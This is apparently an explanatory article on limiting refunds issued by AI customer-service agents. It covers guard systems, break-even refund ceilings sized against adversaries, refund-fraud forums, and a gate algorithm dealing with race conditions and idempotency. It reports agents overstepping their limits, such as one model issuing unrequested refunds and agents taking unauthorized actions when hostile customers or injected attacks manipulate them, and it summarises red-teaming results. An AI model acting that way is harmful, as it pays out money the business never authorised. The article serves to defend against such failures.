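A reviewer is also slower than code. PolicyGuard adds the time of a full model response to every call that would change a record, but it doesn't delay calls that only look something up.

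### Both defences against hostile customers

Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted ToolGuard and PolicyGuard to their simulated shop and tested them against the same persistent, adaptive customers. The average rate of broad failures, which include both unauthorized actions and legitimate work left undone, fell from 39.3% to 30.9% with ToolGuard and 29.9% with PolicyGuard. Even if the whole improvement came from preventing unauthorized actions, the agents would still have taken such actions in roughly 8% or 9% of hostile conversations, down from 17.3%.

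Each defence could miss violations. The ToolGuard checks used the details of the proposed call, the shop's database and the results of earlier calls. They could not catch a violation evident only from the conversation, and they enforced only the rules someone had written into them. PolicyGuard received the whole conversation but could misjudge it. If a technical error made the review fail, the software let the call through. That may be tolerable for a change of address, but a refund gate should block the refund if it can't complete its check.

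PolicyGuard also seems to have made some agents less useful. Hashemi Rad and colleagues scored agents on refusing attacks, giving credit only to the extent that an agent could also complete similar honest requests. ToolGuard raised this score for every agent, by 8.6 percentage points on average. PolicyGuard raised it by 2.0 points on average and slightly lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kang and colleagues found the reverse with the airline, where the code checks obstructed honest customers more. The results probably differ because the two teams used different rules and policies, so a company can't assume that either method will obstruct its own honest customers less.

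These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a whole returns policy automatically, but less so for a refund ceiling. A ceiling only has to keep the agent from paying out more than a fixed amount, however wrong the agent is about the customer, so it does not have to determine who deserves a refund.

### As close to the money as possible

A gate on the agent's refund tool covers only the refunds that go through that tool. If an engineer later gives the agent another way to pay, or connects a second agent to the same payment account, the gate won't apply unless someone remembers to extend it. OpenAI therefore advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and says that payment actions should enforce thresholds themselves. A limit in the payment system applies to a refund no matter which program requested it.

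OpenAI also distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A reviewing model can flag an ambiguous request and recommend escalation, but in OpenAI's view such advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. By that standard, a company could reasonably use PolicyGuard to flag doubtful refunds below the ceiling, but not to enforce the ceiling.

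Enforcing the limit in the payment system has a drawback, because that system may have less information about the conversation. If it only compares the $200 request on order B with the original payment, the request will pass. It can't detect that the refund exceeds the session ceiling unless the shop's software also reports which session the request came from and how much the agent has already refunded in that session.

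It makes sense to enforce limits in both the gate and the payment system. The gate can enforce the session ceiling, while the payment system enforces limits that don't depend on the session, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. None of the experiments described here tested a limit in the payment system, so the case for one rests on this reasoning alone.

Neither limit is much use if the agent can bypass it. An agent that can run its own code and read the shop's payment password could send a request directly to the payment company without going through the gate. OpenAI recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the model's input and issuing short-lived ones that work only for a particular task and system.

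### Would a better model make the gate unnecessary?

Models differ a great deal in how well they resist hostile customers, and the best may keep improving. Some evidence also suggests that added checks help better agents less. In the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, ToolGuard lowered the failure rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12 percentage points and that of Opus 4.8 by only 1.5. In the airline tests, it took Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most reliable of the three agents, from 72% to 58%. For a company with a very good agent, a long list of coded rules might well do more harm than good.

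A refund ceiling is different because it barely hinders a good agent. The check takes almost no time, and it blocks only refunds that the company would want staff to review anyway. A better model makes an attack less likely to work, but it doesn't limit how much is refunded when one does.

A more capable model doesn't always handle money more carefully. When Stettler and colleagues left only the support specialist to handle the $1,200 request, Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two strongest models in the test, issued four of the six unrequested refunds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, issued none.

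An agent that follows policy with honest customers can also fail with hostile ones, so a company that tests only ordinary requests may get little warning. In the simulated shop that Kamath and colleagues used, Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 93% of tasks with honest customers, but in only 24% of attempts with hostile ones.

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about whether a model will obey its limits. In another Skilder test, a security employee asked for an investigation that included two forbidden steps, one of them a full export of a customer's personal data. Opus 4.7 behaved correctly in all ten trials, although it had the tools to do everything the employee asked. Together, the six models behaved correctly in only 12 of 60 trials. Stettler and colleagues warn against treating a record like Opus 4.7's as a safeguard, because the agent still had access to the forbidden tools.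 A company would also have to repeat the tests each time it changed models, while a ceiling in code would still apply.

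## Why size the limit for an adversary rather than for mistakes?

A refund ceiling in code holds no matter what the agent does, but somebody still has to choose the amount. Setting it a little above the largest sums the agent has refunded by mistake works tolerably well against further mistakes, but badly against an attacker, who will ask for as much as the ceiling allows.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

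A company can forecast its monthly loss from an agent's honest mistakes by multiplying the number of sessions, the error rate and the average loss per error. The agent might misread a price in one session and refund a delivery charge it should have kept in another. Most such errors are small and largely unrelated, and few come near the refund ceiling.

A forecast of losses from ordinary mistakes fails once an adversary is involved. Attackers ask for the maximum. They repeat whatever works, target the kind of request the agent handles worst, and may also tell others. The size of each loss then depends on the limit, and losses become more frequent when the attack is more profitable.

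Computer security has long distinguished between deliberate attacks and chance failures. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify people and approve transactions. An opponent may control the network that a protocol runs on, and they compare writing one to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with the more common job of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary makes things fail "again and again".

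One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to pay out limited sums overnight, while its main computers were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card. The machines could then check the PIN without contacting the bank. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He then taught the trick to other thieves. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal online.

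That card combined someone else's valid account number with the thief's own PIN, which a random fault would almost never do. An engineer who considered only how often cards go wrong would have had no reason to worry about it.

### How refund fraudsters behave

People who defraud human customer-service staff already behave much as the second model predicts. Sun, Oest and colleagues (*Having Your Cake and Eating It*, 2021) studied four online forums where specialists offer, for a fee, to get a customer a refund while the customer keeps the goods. They identified 2,251 of these specialists, who together targeted 264 merchants.

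Expensive orders are more likely to trigger an investigation, so many of the specialists advertise the largest order they will take on for each shop. One well-known specialist accepted Walmart orders of up to $30,000, while another stopped at $600. Both are trying to estimate how much they can take without being investigated, though they evidently disagree on the amount. They would not need to estimate it if the refund ceiling were published or easy to discover.

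The sums are also much larger than those from a typical mistake. Sun and colleagues joined one specialist's Telegram group and collected screenshots of refunds over about three months. The 85 that showed an amount totaled about $81,000, or roughly $950 each. People probably post their more impressive refunds, and the researchers couldn't authenticate every screenshot, though two merchants confirmed several of the frauds.

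Knowledge spreads quickly in these forums, where members sell tutorials and help beginners who get stuck. Among 94 beginners who reported both failures and successes, half had posted about their first success within 47 days of joining. SC Media's *Refund fraud evolves into packaged digital products on underground markets* describes a later stage of the same trade, in which sellers offer refund methods as digital products.

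Attacks on AI agents can spread in a similar way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in indirect injection, where some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. An attacker who finds a method that works on one shop's agent may therefore have a good start on attacking the next.

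An attacker can also choose the weakest case, which changes where a company should direct its effort. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a fixed budget for protecting several sites. In their model, the best plan against chance concentrates the money where it does the most good, while the best plan against an adversary spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Likewise, a shop worried about mistakes would start with the errors that cost it most in total, but one worried about attackers has to consider how much its worst-handled request could cost, even if no customer has made that request yet.

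### One shop under both models

Suppose the invented shop's agent handles 10,000 ordinary sessions a month and refunds an average of $15 too much in 1% of them. These 100 mistakes cost the shop $1,500. A $500 ceiling looks harmless because hardly any mistake comes close to it, and lowering the ceiling to $150 would save almost nothing.

Suppose an attacker finds an approach that works in 2% of tries. Each try costs them $3, including accounts, software and their own time, and their orders are large enough to reach the refund ceiling. If they make 1,000 tries in a month, they spend $3,000 and succeed about 20 times. With a $500 ceiling, they take about $10,000 in refunds.

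| Session ceiling | Loss to mistakes | Attacker takes | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | about $1,500 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| $150 | about $1,500 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $500 | about $1,500 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

Raising the refund ceiling barely changes how much the shop loses to mistakes, but it increases an attacker's takings proportionally. The shop's refund records from before the attack would not show this, because they contain only losses from mistakes.

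### The break-even ceiling

At $150, the attacker only breaks even. The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds, *c* the cost of a try and *L* the session ceiling. An attacker who makes *n* tries expects to take *npL* and spends *nc*, which leaves a profit of

*n*(*pL* − *c*).

This is positive only if *L* is greater than *c*/*p*, so the break-even ceiling is the cost per try divided by the success rate. With a cost of $3 and a success rate of 2%, the ceiling is $3 ÷ 0.02, or $150. The attacker also spends $150 per success on average, since each success takes an average of 50 tries.

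On average, each try makes the attacker money if the ceiling is above $150 and loses money if it is below, however many tries the attacker makes. With a ceiling above $150, the attacker therefore has no financial reason to stop at 1,000 tries.

The rule is hard to apply because a company rarely knows *p* or *c*, and the result is very sensitive to both. If a script cuts the cost of a try from $3 to 30 cents, the break-even ceiling falls to $15, which is too low to be much use to most shops. If a try still costs $3 but succeeds 10% of the time, the ceiling is $30. Simulated customers have usually got agents to break their rules more than 2% of the time, so the invented 2% is not pessimistic.

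An average success rate can understate the risk. Suppose customers can make ten kinds of request, and the agent never gives in to an attacker on nine of them but gives in 20% of the time on the tenth. An attacker who spreads attempts evenly across all ten succeeds 2% of the time, but one who has found the weak one succeeds 20% of the time, which lowers the break-even ceiling from $150 to $15. The company should therefore set the ceiling using the highest success rate an attacker is likely to find.

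Other costs raise the break-even ceiling. A refund may arrive as a gift card, which the attacker then has to sell. Sun and colleagues quote one buyer who offered 70% of a card's value. At that price, the break-even ceiling in the example rises to about $214.

The specialists in that study charged 15% to 30% of the order's value, with a minimum of $30 to $50. A customer who pays a $35 minimum fee gains nothing from a $35 refund, so at those prices a ceiling that low would remove the financial reason to hire a specialist. But the fees date from before 2021 and were for deceiving human staff, often by phone. A customer who can get a refund from an AI agent by pasting in a script doesn't need to hire anyone.

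The shop still loses money if an attack happens at the ceiling where the attacker only breaks even. In the example, it pays out $3,000 at a $150 ceiling, twice the cost of its ordinary mistakes. The lower ceiling removes the attacker's reason to attack.

### How many tries until one works

A company that tests its agent and finds that attacks succeed 2% of the time may feel fairly safe. But that is the rate for a single try. The chance that one try fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

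1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries, which cost $105 in total. The chance rises to about 64% after 50 tries and about 95% after 150.

This matters most when a single success is worth a lot. If the shop had no ceiling, an attacker who had kept the goods from a $2,000 order could spend $150 on 50 tries for a 64% chance of a full refund. Halving the agent's failure rate to 1% would help only a little, because 50 tries would still give the attacker a chance of about 39%.

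### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the tries as independent, with a fixed success rate, and assumes that the attacker wants money.

Some evidence supports a fixed success rate, at least when there are many attackers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The contestants had unusual advantages, since they knew exactly which action they had to cause and could read the conversation beforehand. But they had only one turn, whereas a customer can keep arguing.

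An average can hide large differences between cases. NIST tested five hijacking tasks on a model from 2024 and found an average success rate of 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have worked. The tasks probably differed, with some attacks working almost every time and others hardly ever, however often NIST repeated them.

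Attackers can also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) started with a fixed set of injections and revised them for up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. Revision raised this to between 31% and 95%.

The formula for repeated tries predicts these results poorly, with errors in both directions. Against GPT-5.5, 0.49% of the original injections succeeded, which would imply about a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 independent tries. The actual figure was 65%, presumably because the revised attacks were better. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 2.05% succeeded at first, which would imply 73%, but the actual figure was 31%. On many of the tasks, every revision must have failed. Attacks also succeeded less often when the goal was to change something in an application, which is closer to issuing a refund than getting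 the agent to give a particular answer. For those goals, attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, but still on 91% against the most vulnerable agent.

These problems affect the break-even ceiling less, because it depends only on the average number of successes per try, which is the same whether successes come singly or in clusters. But an attacker who learns will have a higher average, so a company that relies on a success rate from fixed scripts will probably set its ceiling too high.

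The assumption that attackers want money is harder to repair. Some people attack an agent for amusement, as Anthropic's staff did with their office shop, and others may want to hurt the company. Making the attack unprofitable won't stop either group. A ceiling still limits what they get from each session, but the total depends on limits that apply across sessions.

### Most customers are honest

Nearly all customers want only what the shop owes them, so the most common objection to sizing the limit for an adversary is that it is unfair to them. In the example, about 91% of the month's sessions are honest, and the attacker's 1,000 sessions make up the other 9%. Yet with the $500 ceiling, the attacker accounts for $10,000 of the $11,500 the shop loses, because the attacker's successful refunds are much larger than ordinary mistakes.

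The objection is stronger if attacks are rare. If such an attacker appears in one month out of 20, the average loss at a $500 ceiling is $500 a month, only a third of the cost of honest mistakes. A company might reasonably accept that. But it would be unwise to treat the one-in-20 rate as fixed, because the attack is profitable at a $500 ceiling but not at $150.

Customers' honesty also varies, so a company cannot simply look it up. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) considers people it calls "honest but opportunistic", who make real purchases and permitted returns but time them to keep cashback on goods they have sent back. It proposes checks on each refund and each use of the reward. Like a refund ceiling, these checks work the same way whether the requests come from one person or from a script that makes hundreds an hour.

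Most customers are honest, and a low ceiling will make some of them wait for a member of staff. That is a reason to weigh their delay against the money an attacker could take, but past mistakes are still not a good guide to how much that would be.

### Monitoring will catch abuse

A company could instead set a generous ceiling and watch for attacks. In the example, the attacker adds about 33 sessions a day to the usual 333, and almost all of the added sessions end in refusal, so anyone tracking refused requests might well notice. *LaCache* (2026), which studies attacks on stored model replies, applies the same formula for repeated tries and notes that an attacker who needs about a hundred tries is far more visible to ordinary monitoring.

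The 20 successful refunds in a month are much harder to see among 100 honest mistakes and all the refunds the shop was right to pay. *Refund abuse*, a merchant guide from the payment company Stripe, explains that this kind of fraud passes through the ordinary refund process and often leaves no record of anything unusual. It doesn't show up in the rate of chargebacks (payments that customers dispute through their bank), which merchants often watch for signs of fraud.

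Acting on a suspicion risks punishing innocent people. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes an invented case in which delivery couriers share the proceeds of false "never arrived" claims with regular customers. The investigator has a full year of records and must close the guilty accounts, but innocent people with similar records far outnumber the fraudsters. Dismissing an honest courier costs the company about $384 in lost profit, while each fraudulent partnership costs it about $140 in refunds. On those two figures alone, the company should act only when it is more than 73% sure. Four of the 14 AI models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, got full marks, and the other ten scored zero. The best models can evidently do this kind of detective work, but by the time a year's evidence has built up, the company has already paid the refunds.

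Getting the money back may not be worth the trouble. In interviews for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), 12 of 17 merchants and staff said that assembling evidence cost them far more than claiming a refund cost the customer. Some paid small claims just to avoid a bad review. Sun and colleagues describe thieves who take a refund as a gift card and immediately buy goods that ship quickly, so the balance is gone before the merchant can block the card.

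Even a quick response may not end all of an agent's access. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate operations, because access it has already passed to another service may remain valid after the agent stops.

Monitoring changes the calculation in two ways. First, it can cut the number of tries. If the shop shuts the attacker out after 200 tries, about four will have succeeded, which costs the shop $2,000 with a $500 ceiling and $600 with a $150 one. Second, it can make each try more expensive. One seller in the forums that Sun and colleagues studied started the bidding for a stolen Amazon account at $15. If monitoring forces the attacker to buy a new account at that price every ten tries, each try costs $4.50 instead of $3, and the break-even ceiling rises from $150 to $225. Good monitoring can therefore justify a somewhat higher ceiling, if the company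 has evidence of how quickly it works.

### Some mistakes hit every session

The third objection is the most serious because it concerns the model of mistakes itself, which assumes that errors in different sessions are mostly unrelated. Thousands of sessions may share the same AI model, instructions and software, so one fault can affect them all.

Agents that remember earlier cases can reach the same result in another way. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of the harm that such memories can do, an agent that has given full refunds for lost packages starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods. In another, the agent concludes from a few small refunds that giving a refund is always cheaper than arguing. No one has attacked the agent in either case, yet it would repeat the mistake whenever a similar request came in.

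Faults like these can cost more than the attacker does. Suppose a software update makes the invented shop's agent refund $40 too much in every session for a day. Over about 333 sessions, the shop loses roughly $13,300. If the refunds are small, neither a $150 ceiling nor a $500 one prevents any of that loss. If the fault instead makes the agent refund $400 in every session, the shop pays out about $133,000 with the higher ceiling. With the lower one it pays at most about $50,000, which is still far more than the $1,500 it expected to lose in a month.

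The break-even ceiling deters attackers by making an attack unprofitable, which has no effect on a software fault. The ceiling will still reduce the damage from a fault that causes very large refunds. Anderson and Needham similarly suggested that lessons from programming Satan's computer, which an adversary controls, might help with Murphy's, which fails by accident. The shop also needs a limit on total refunds across all sessions, because the ceiling won't stop a small overpayment repeated in every session.

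## How does a refund check work, step by step?

Before each refund, a gate that enforces a session ceiling needs two figures: how much of the order's price the shop can still refund, and how much the agent may still refund in that session. The arithmetic is simple, but keeping both figures correct is harder when refunds overlap, a payment company doesn't respond, or someone else has already refunded the order.

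### The algorithm

In outline, the check looks like this:

```
refund(order_id, amount):                  # the model supplies only these
    customer, session = from the login     # never from the model

    in one indivisible step:
        order = look up order_id
        refuse unless order belongs to customer
        refuse unless amount is positive, in the order's currency

        balance   = order.paid - order.refunded - order.pending
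        remaining = CEILING - session.total
        refuse if amount > the smaller of balance and remaining

        reserve: add amount to order.pending and session.total
                 save a new payment key with the reservation

    pay amount to the order's original payment method, using the key

    if paid:      move amount from order.pending to order.refunded
    if failed:    subtract amount from order.pending and session.total
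    if unknown:   keep the reservation and find out what happened

    if any check cannot run: refuse
```

The model supplies an order number and an amount, and the shop's own systems supply everything else. *Rogue Agents*, an article for developers from the communications software company Twilio, recommends treating a language model as an untrusted client, like a customer's web browser. A well-built shop looks up the price in its own database instead of accepting it from the browser, because the customer could have altered it.

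The customer's identity needs the same treatment. If the refund tool has a field for a customer number, an attacker can get the model to enter someone else's, and the gate then checks the order against the wrong person. Arcjet's *How to prevent a malicious tool call from hijacking your AI agent*, from a company that sells such checks, calls a check with this flaw "decorative". In Twilio's product, software outside the model attaches the customer's identity and the session number to each tool call, so nothing in the conversation can change them.

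The check has to use the customer's login as well as the agent's. A sample rule from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. The rule identifies the agent but not the customer it is talking to. On its own, it would let one customer get the agent to refund another customer's order.

Some shops let people chat without logging in. In the simulated shop that Kamath and colleagues used, customers could identify themselves with an email address, or with a name and postcode, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could have posed as that customer. A shop without logins could send a one-time code to the email address on the order before it allows any refund.

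The refund amount has to be positive because a negative amount, such as −$100, is below any ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is $150 and the running total is $90. If the gate reserved −$100, the total would fall to −$10, and the agent could refund $160 until the payment company rejected the negative refund.

Currencies and units can also cause errors. Adyen, a payment company, requires a refund to be in the same currency as the original payment, according to its guide *Refund*. A shop that sells in several currencies must therefore convert each refund to a single currency before adding it to the running total. Stripe expects amounts in the smallest unit of a currency, so a $10 refund is entered as 1000. If a $150 ceiling is stored in cents, as 15,000, but the gate compares it with an amount in dollars, the ceiling becomes $15,000.

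A payment system may accept more inputs than the model should control. *Refund Input*, from the online shop platform Shopify, lists the fields that a program can send with a refund. One field, allowOverRefunding, lets refunds exceed what the customer paid, and others set the currency and the refund method. Over-refunding is off by default, but if a developer gives the model a tool that includes every field, an attacker can try to get the model to turn it on.

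The last line of the algorithm is easy to get wrong. When a developer calls Arcjet's software directly, the software allows an action by default if a check fails to run. Arcjet's sample refund code therefore tests for that case and refuses the refund. This means honest customers have to wait for staff during an outage.

### Where the money goes

The gate takes the payment method from the order. Many payment companies also enforce the rule that a refund can go only to the payment method the customer originally used, including Stripe (*Refund and cancel payments*) and Clover (*Create a refund*). In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, a customer wanted a card payment refunded to PayPal. With this gate, that request would have failed because the tool has no field for a PayPal account.

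The rule mainly protects against impostors. Someone who has broken into another person's account can persuade the agent to issue a refund, but the money goes to the owner's card. The rule does little against customers who cheat from their own accounts, since they want the refund on their own card. Adyen says refunding the original payment method also helps against people who return stolen goods.

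Adyen also offers refunds that aren't tied to an earlier payment and can go to any card or bank account the shop specifies. A shop needs Adyen's approval to use them. Even an approved shop shouldn't let the agent issue them, since an attacker could choose where the money goes.

A customer may say that their old card no longer works, which is sometimes true but is also a convenient excuse for redirecting a refund. The gate can usually send the money to the old card anyway. Stripe explains that when a card has expired or been cancelled, the bank that issued it usually credits the refund to the replacement card, and otherwise usually pays the customer another way. If the refund fails, staff can arrange another payment.

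### Why the total cannot exceed the ceiling

Let *C* be the session ceiling, *T* the running total and *a* the amount of a new request. The running total starts at zero. The gate allows a request only if

*a* ≤ *C* − *T*,

so once it has reserved the money, the new total *T* + *a* is at most *C*. A refusal leaves the total unchanged, and a confirmed failure lowers it. The running total therefore never exceeds the ceiling.

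The agent never refunds more than the running total, because the gate reserves each amount before paying it and releases the reservation only if the payment has definitely failed. For the same reason, the agent can't refund more on any order than that order's balance.

This proof holds even if an attacker dictates every tool call, because it assumes nothing about the model or the customer. It does assume that the shop's software sends every refund the agent can issue through the gate, never reserves the same money for two requests, and makes at most one payment per reservation. A company can test these assumptions without a model by sending the gate long random sequences of requests, many at the same moment, and comparing the payments with the ceiling.

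The approach is much older than AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that the main security concern for a business is keeping its records correct, while military rules concentrated on keeping information secret. They based their policy on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

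A well-formed transaction changes records only in ways that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk records matching entries in two accounts instead of overwriting one account's balance. A refund gate works the same way. The model can't edit the running total or an order's balance. It can only request a refund, and the gate then updates both figures or neither.

The saved reservations are also an audit trail that the agent can't rewrite. They show what the agent refunded and when, but not whether the reason it gave was true.

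### Four requests at the invented shop

Order A cost $120 and the shop has already refunded $30 of it, so its refundable balance is $90. Order B has a balance of $200. Suppose an attacker controls a session with a $150 ceiling and makes four requests:

| Request | Order's balance | Left in session | Decision | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 on A | $90 | $150 | Allowed | $90 |
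| $100 on B | $200 | $60 | Refused | $90 |
| $60 on B | $200 | $60 | Allowed | $150 |
| $1 on B | $140 | $0 | Refused | $150 |

The gate should refuse the $100 request rather than pay the remaining $60, because the agent may already have promised the customer $100, and a smaller payment that nobody requested would confuse the customer and anyone who reads the records later. After a refusal, the agent can request less or escalate the whole $100.

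An attacker can find out how much of the ceiling is left by asking for less each time until a request succeeds, so a company shouldn't count on keeping the ceiling secret. In this session, the attacker gets $150 whether or not they know the ceiling in advance.

### What each check does alone

With only some of the checks, the same two orders can cost the shop more:

| Checks in place | Most the agent can refund | How |
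|---|---|---|
| Order balances | $290 | $90 on A and $200 on B |
| Order balances and a $100 per-call cap | $290 | $90 on A, then $100 on B twice |
| Session ceiling | $150 | All of it on A, where only $90 remains |
| Order balances and session ceiling | $150 | No more than $90 of it on A |

Order balances stop the agent from refunding more than the customer paid. But they rise with the customer's purchases, so a customer with $5,000 of refundable orders could get all $5,000 back.

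Adding a per-call cap of $100 doesn't lower the total, because the attacker splits the refund on B in two. The same problem occurs beyond refunds. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the agents tested could be led through harmful sequences of individually harmless tool calls more than 90% of the time.

AWS's $500 rule is also a per-call cap. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that standard rules evaluate only the current request, and the only details of the call they receive are the tool's own inputs. Such a rule can compare the requested amount with $500, but it can't check the order's balance or earlier refunds in the session.

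Limiting the number of refunds helps somewhat. Arcjet's sample code checks who owns the order and how much of it is refundable, then allows each customer up to ten refunds in a burst and about five a minute after that. It sends refunds above a set threshold to staff but doesn't track the total amount refunded. If the threshold were $100, the agent could refund $1,000 in one burst without anyone's approval, provided the customer's orders were large enough.

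A session ceiling without order balances has the opposite weakness. The agent could refund $150 on order A, bringing the total refunded on a $120 order to $180. Stripe and Adyen would refuse the excess. But Amazon Pay's *Refund* lets a shop refund more than the customer paid, by up to 15% or $75, whichever is less. That would allow an extra $18 on order A, so a shop can't assume that its payment company enforces the exact limit the shop wants.

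Companies can now buy software that keeps a running total. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up the transfers an agent requests within a session and refuses any that would bring the sum to 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the rule allows the first two and refuses the third.

But the AWS example counts only the last five minutes. If a shop copied it with a limit of $150, an attacker could take almost $150 every five minutes, or nearly $1,800 in an hour. AWS allows the rule to look back up to 24 hours, which is long enough for most conversations, though the count still restarts in a new session.

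### Two refunds at once

The running total can also fail when two refunds overlap. Suppose the total is $90 and the gate receives two $60 requests on order B at almost the same moment. The model may have produced both in one reply, or the customer may have the same chat open in two browser tabs. If the gate records each refund only after paying it, the following can happen:

1. Both requests read a running total of $90.
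2. For each one, the gate adds $60, gets $150 and allows the refund.
3. Both refunds go out, so the agent has now refunded $210.
4. For each one, the gate records a new total of $150.

The shop has paid $60 more than the ceiling, but its running total doesn't show the excess. The payment company won't block either refund, because order B's balance covers both.

Programmers call this kind of error a race condition. It can go unnoticed for a long time in a shop with little traffic, where two requests rarely arrive so close together. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) points out that an attacker can write a program to trigger such errors deliberately. Warszawski and Bailis built a tool to look for these errors in e-commerce software and found 22 new vulnerabilities, which may affect two million sites or more, according to the paper's slides.

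Rules written for agents can contain the same error. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a $5,000 cap on an agent's transfers. Suppose three requests for $2,000 transfers arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Adding up requests instead would block the third. In Dogwood, the language AWS uses for these rules, the two versions differ by one word.

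Counting requests is safer, but it can shortchange an honest customer. AWS records a request as soon as it authorizes it, so a refund that later fails still uses up part of the allowance. A gate that reserves the money itself can release it once it is certain the refund failed.

To prevent the race, the gate has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible, or atomic, step. It can have the database add $60 to the total only if the result is at most $150. The database then handles the two requests one after the other. The first raises the total to $150. The second would exceed the limit, so the total stays the same and the gate refuses the request.

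Grouping the steps into a database transaction isn't always enough. Warszawski and Bailis explain that databases often run transactions under "weak isolation", which lets simultaneous transactions interfere with one another. Two transactions might both read $90 before either writes a new total. Developers need to confirm that their database's settings prevent this, or use a single conditional update like the one described above.

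The atomic step should cover the order as well as the session. Otherwise, an attacker with two chats open could request the same $90 refund on order A in both, and each request would be within its session's ceiling. Wix, a website-building company, allows only one pending refund per payment, according to its guide *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*. This rule prevents two overlapping refunds on order A, but not overlapping refunds on orders A and B in the same session.

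The payment should come after the atomic step because it may take several seconds. If it were part of that step, the gate would have to block every other request on that order or session until the payment company replied.

### Payments with an unknown result

Sometimes the gate sends a refund request and the connection drops before it gets an answer. The payment company may have issued the refund or may never have received the request, so sending it again risks paying twice. Wix describes a merchant who wants to refund one $25 item from a $100 order but accidentally sends the request twice and refunds $50. Wix would have rejected the second request if both had been for the full $100, but it has no reason to reject a second partial refund.

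Payment companies prevent this with idempotency keys, unique labels that identify repeated requests as the same operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result if it receives the key again. If the second request has a different amount, Stripe returns an error. Amazon Pay requires a key for every refund, and Shopify has required one since the April 2026 version of its interface.

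The gate should create the key when it makes the reservation and use it for every attempt at that payment. Without a key, a single reservation could lead to two payments. If the running total were $90 and the gate sent a $60 refund twice, the agent would have refunded $210 instead of $150.

A key doesn't prevent a duplicate refund when the model makes the same request twice. After a slow response, the agent might request the $25 refund again, and the gate would treat this as a new refund with its own key. The amount alone doesn't show whether the second request is a mistake, since the customer may be returning two $25 items. The ceiling still holds because the gate reserves money for both requests. A shop can avoid the overpayment by linking each refund to a particular item.

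Even an error message doesn't prove that a refund failed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown when they receive a 500 response, a general server error. After a dropped connection, they can safely retry with the same key for 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, so reusing it could start a second refund. Developers should then check whether the first refund went through, and contact Stripe before repeating it if they can't tell.

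Until the result of a refund is known, the gate has to treat the money as spent. Suppose a $60 refund with an unknown result has brought the total to $150. If the gate released that $60 reservation, an attacker could request another $60, and both payments might arrive. Because the gate keeps the reservation, an honest customer whose refund failed may have to wait for staff.

It can take days to learn whether a refund has succeeded. Adyen at first confirms only that it has received the refund request. It later reports whether it has passed the refund to the card network, which can still reject it a few days later. Even then, Adyen can usually fix the problem and get the money to the customer. If the gate released its reservation at the first report of failure, the customer could end up with two refunds.

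The conversation has probably ended by the time a refund has definitely failed, because Stripe can take up to 30 days to return the money to the shop. The gate should then restore the order's refundable balance, but it no longer needs to change the old session's total.

### Refunds and disputes outside the conversation

Staff may issue refunds through the payment company's website, without going through the agent's gate. These refunds don't count toward the session ceiling, which limits only the agent, but they reduce the order's refundable balance. If staff refunded $50 on order A this morning, the balance is $40, even if the shop's own database shows a different amount.

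The shop can keep its records current by having the payment company notify it of each refund. Stripe sends a notification whenever anyone creates a refund, and recommends that every shop listen for it. But a notification can arrive late, so the refund check also needs some protection when the refund is paid.

Wix lets a program include the amount its records show as already refunded on a payment, and refuses the new refund if that figure is wrong. For order A, the gate would send $30 as the earlier amount. Wix's records would show $80, so Wix would return an error, and the gate could update its own records and check again.

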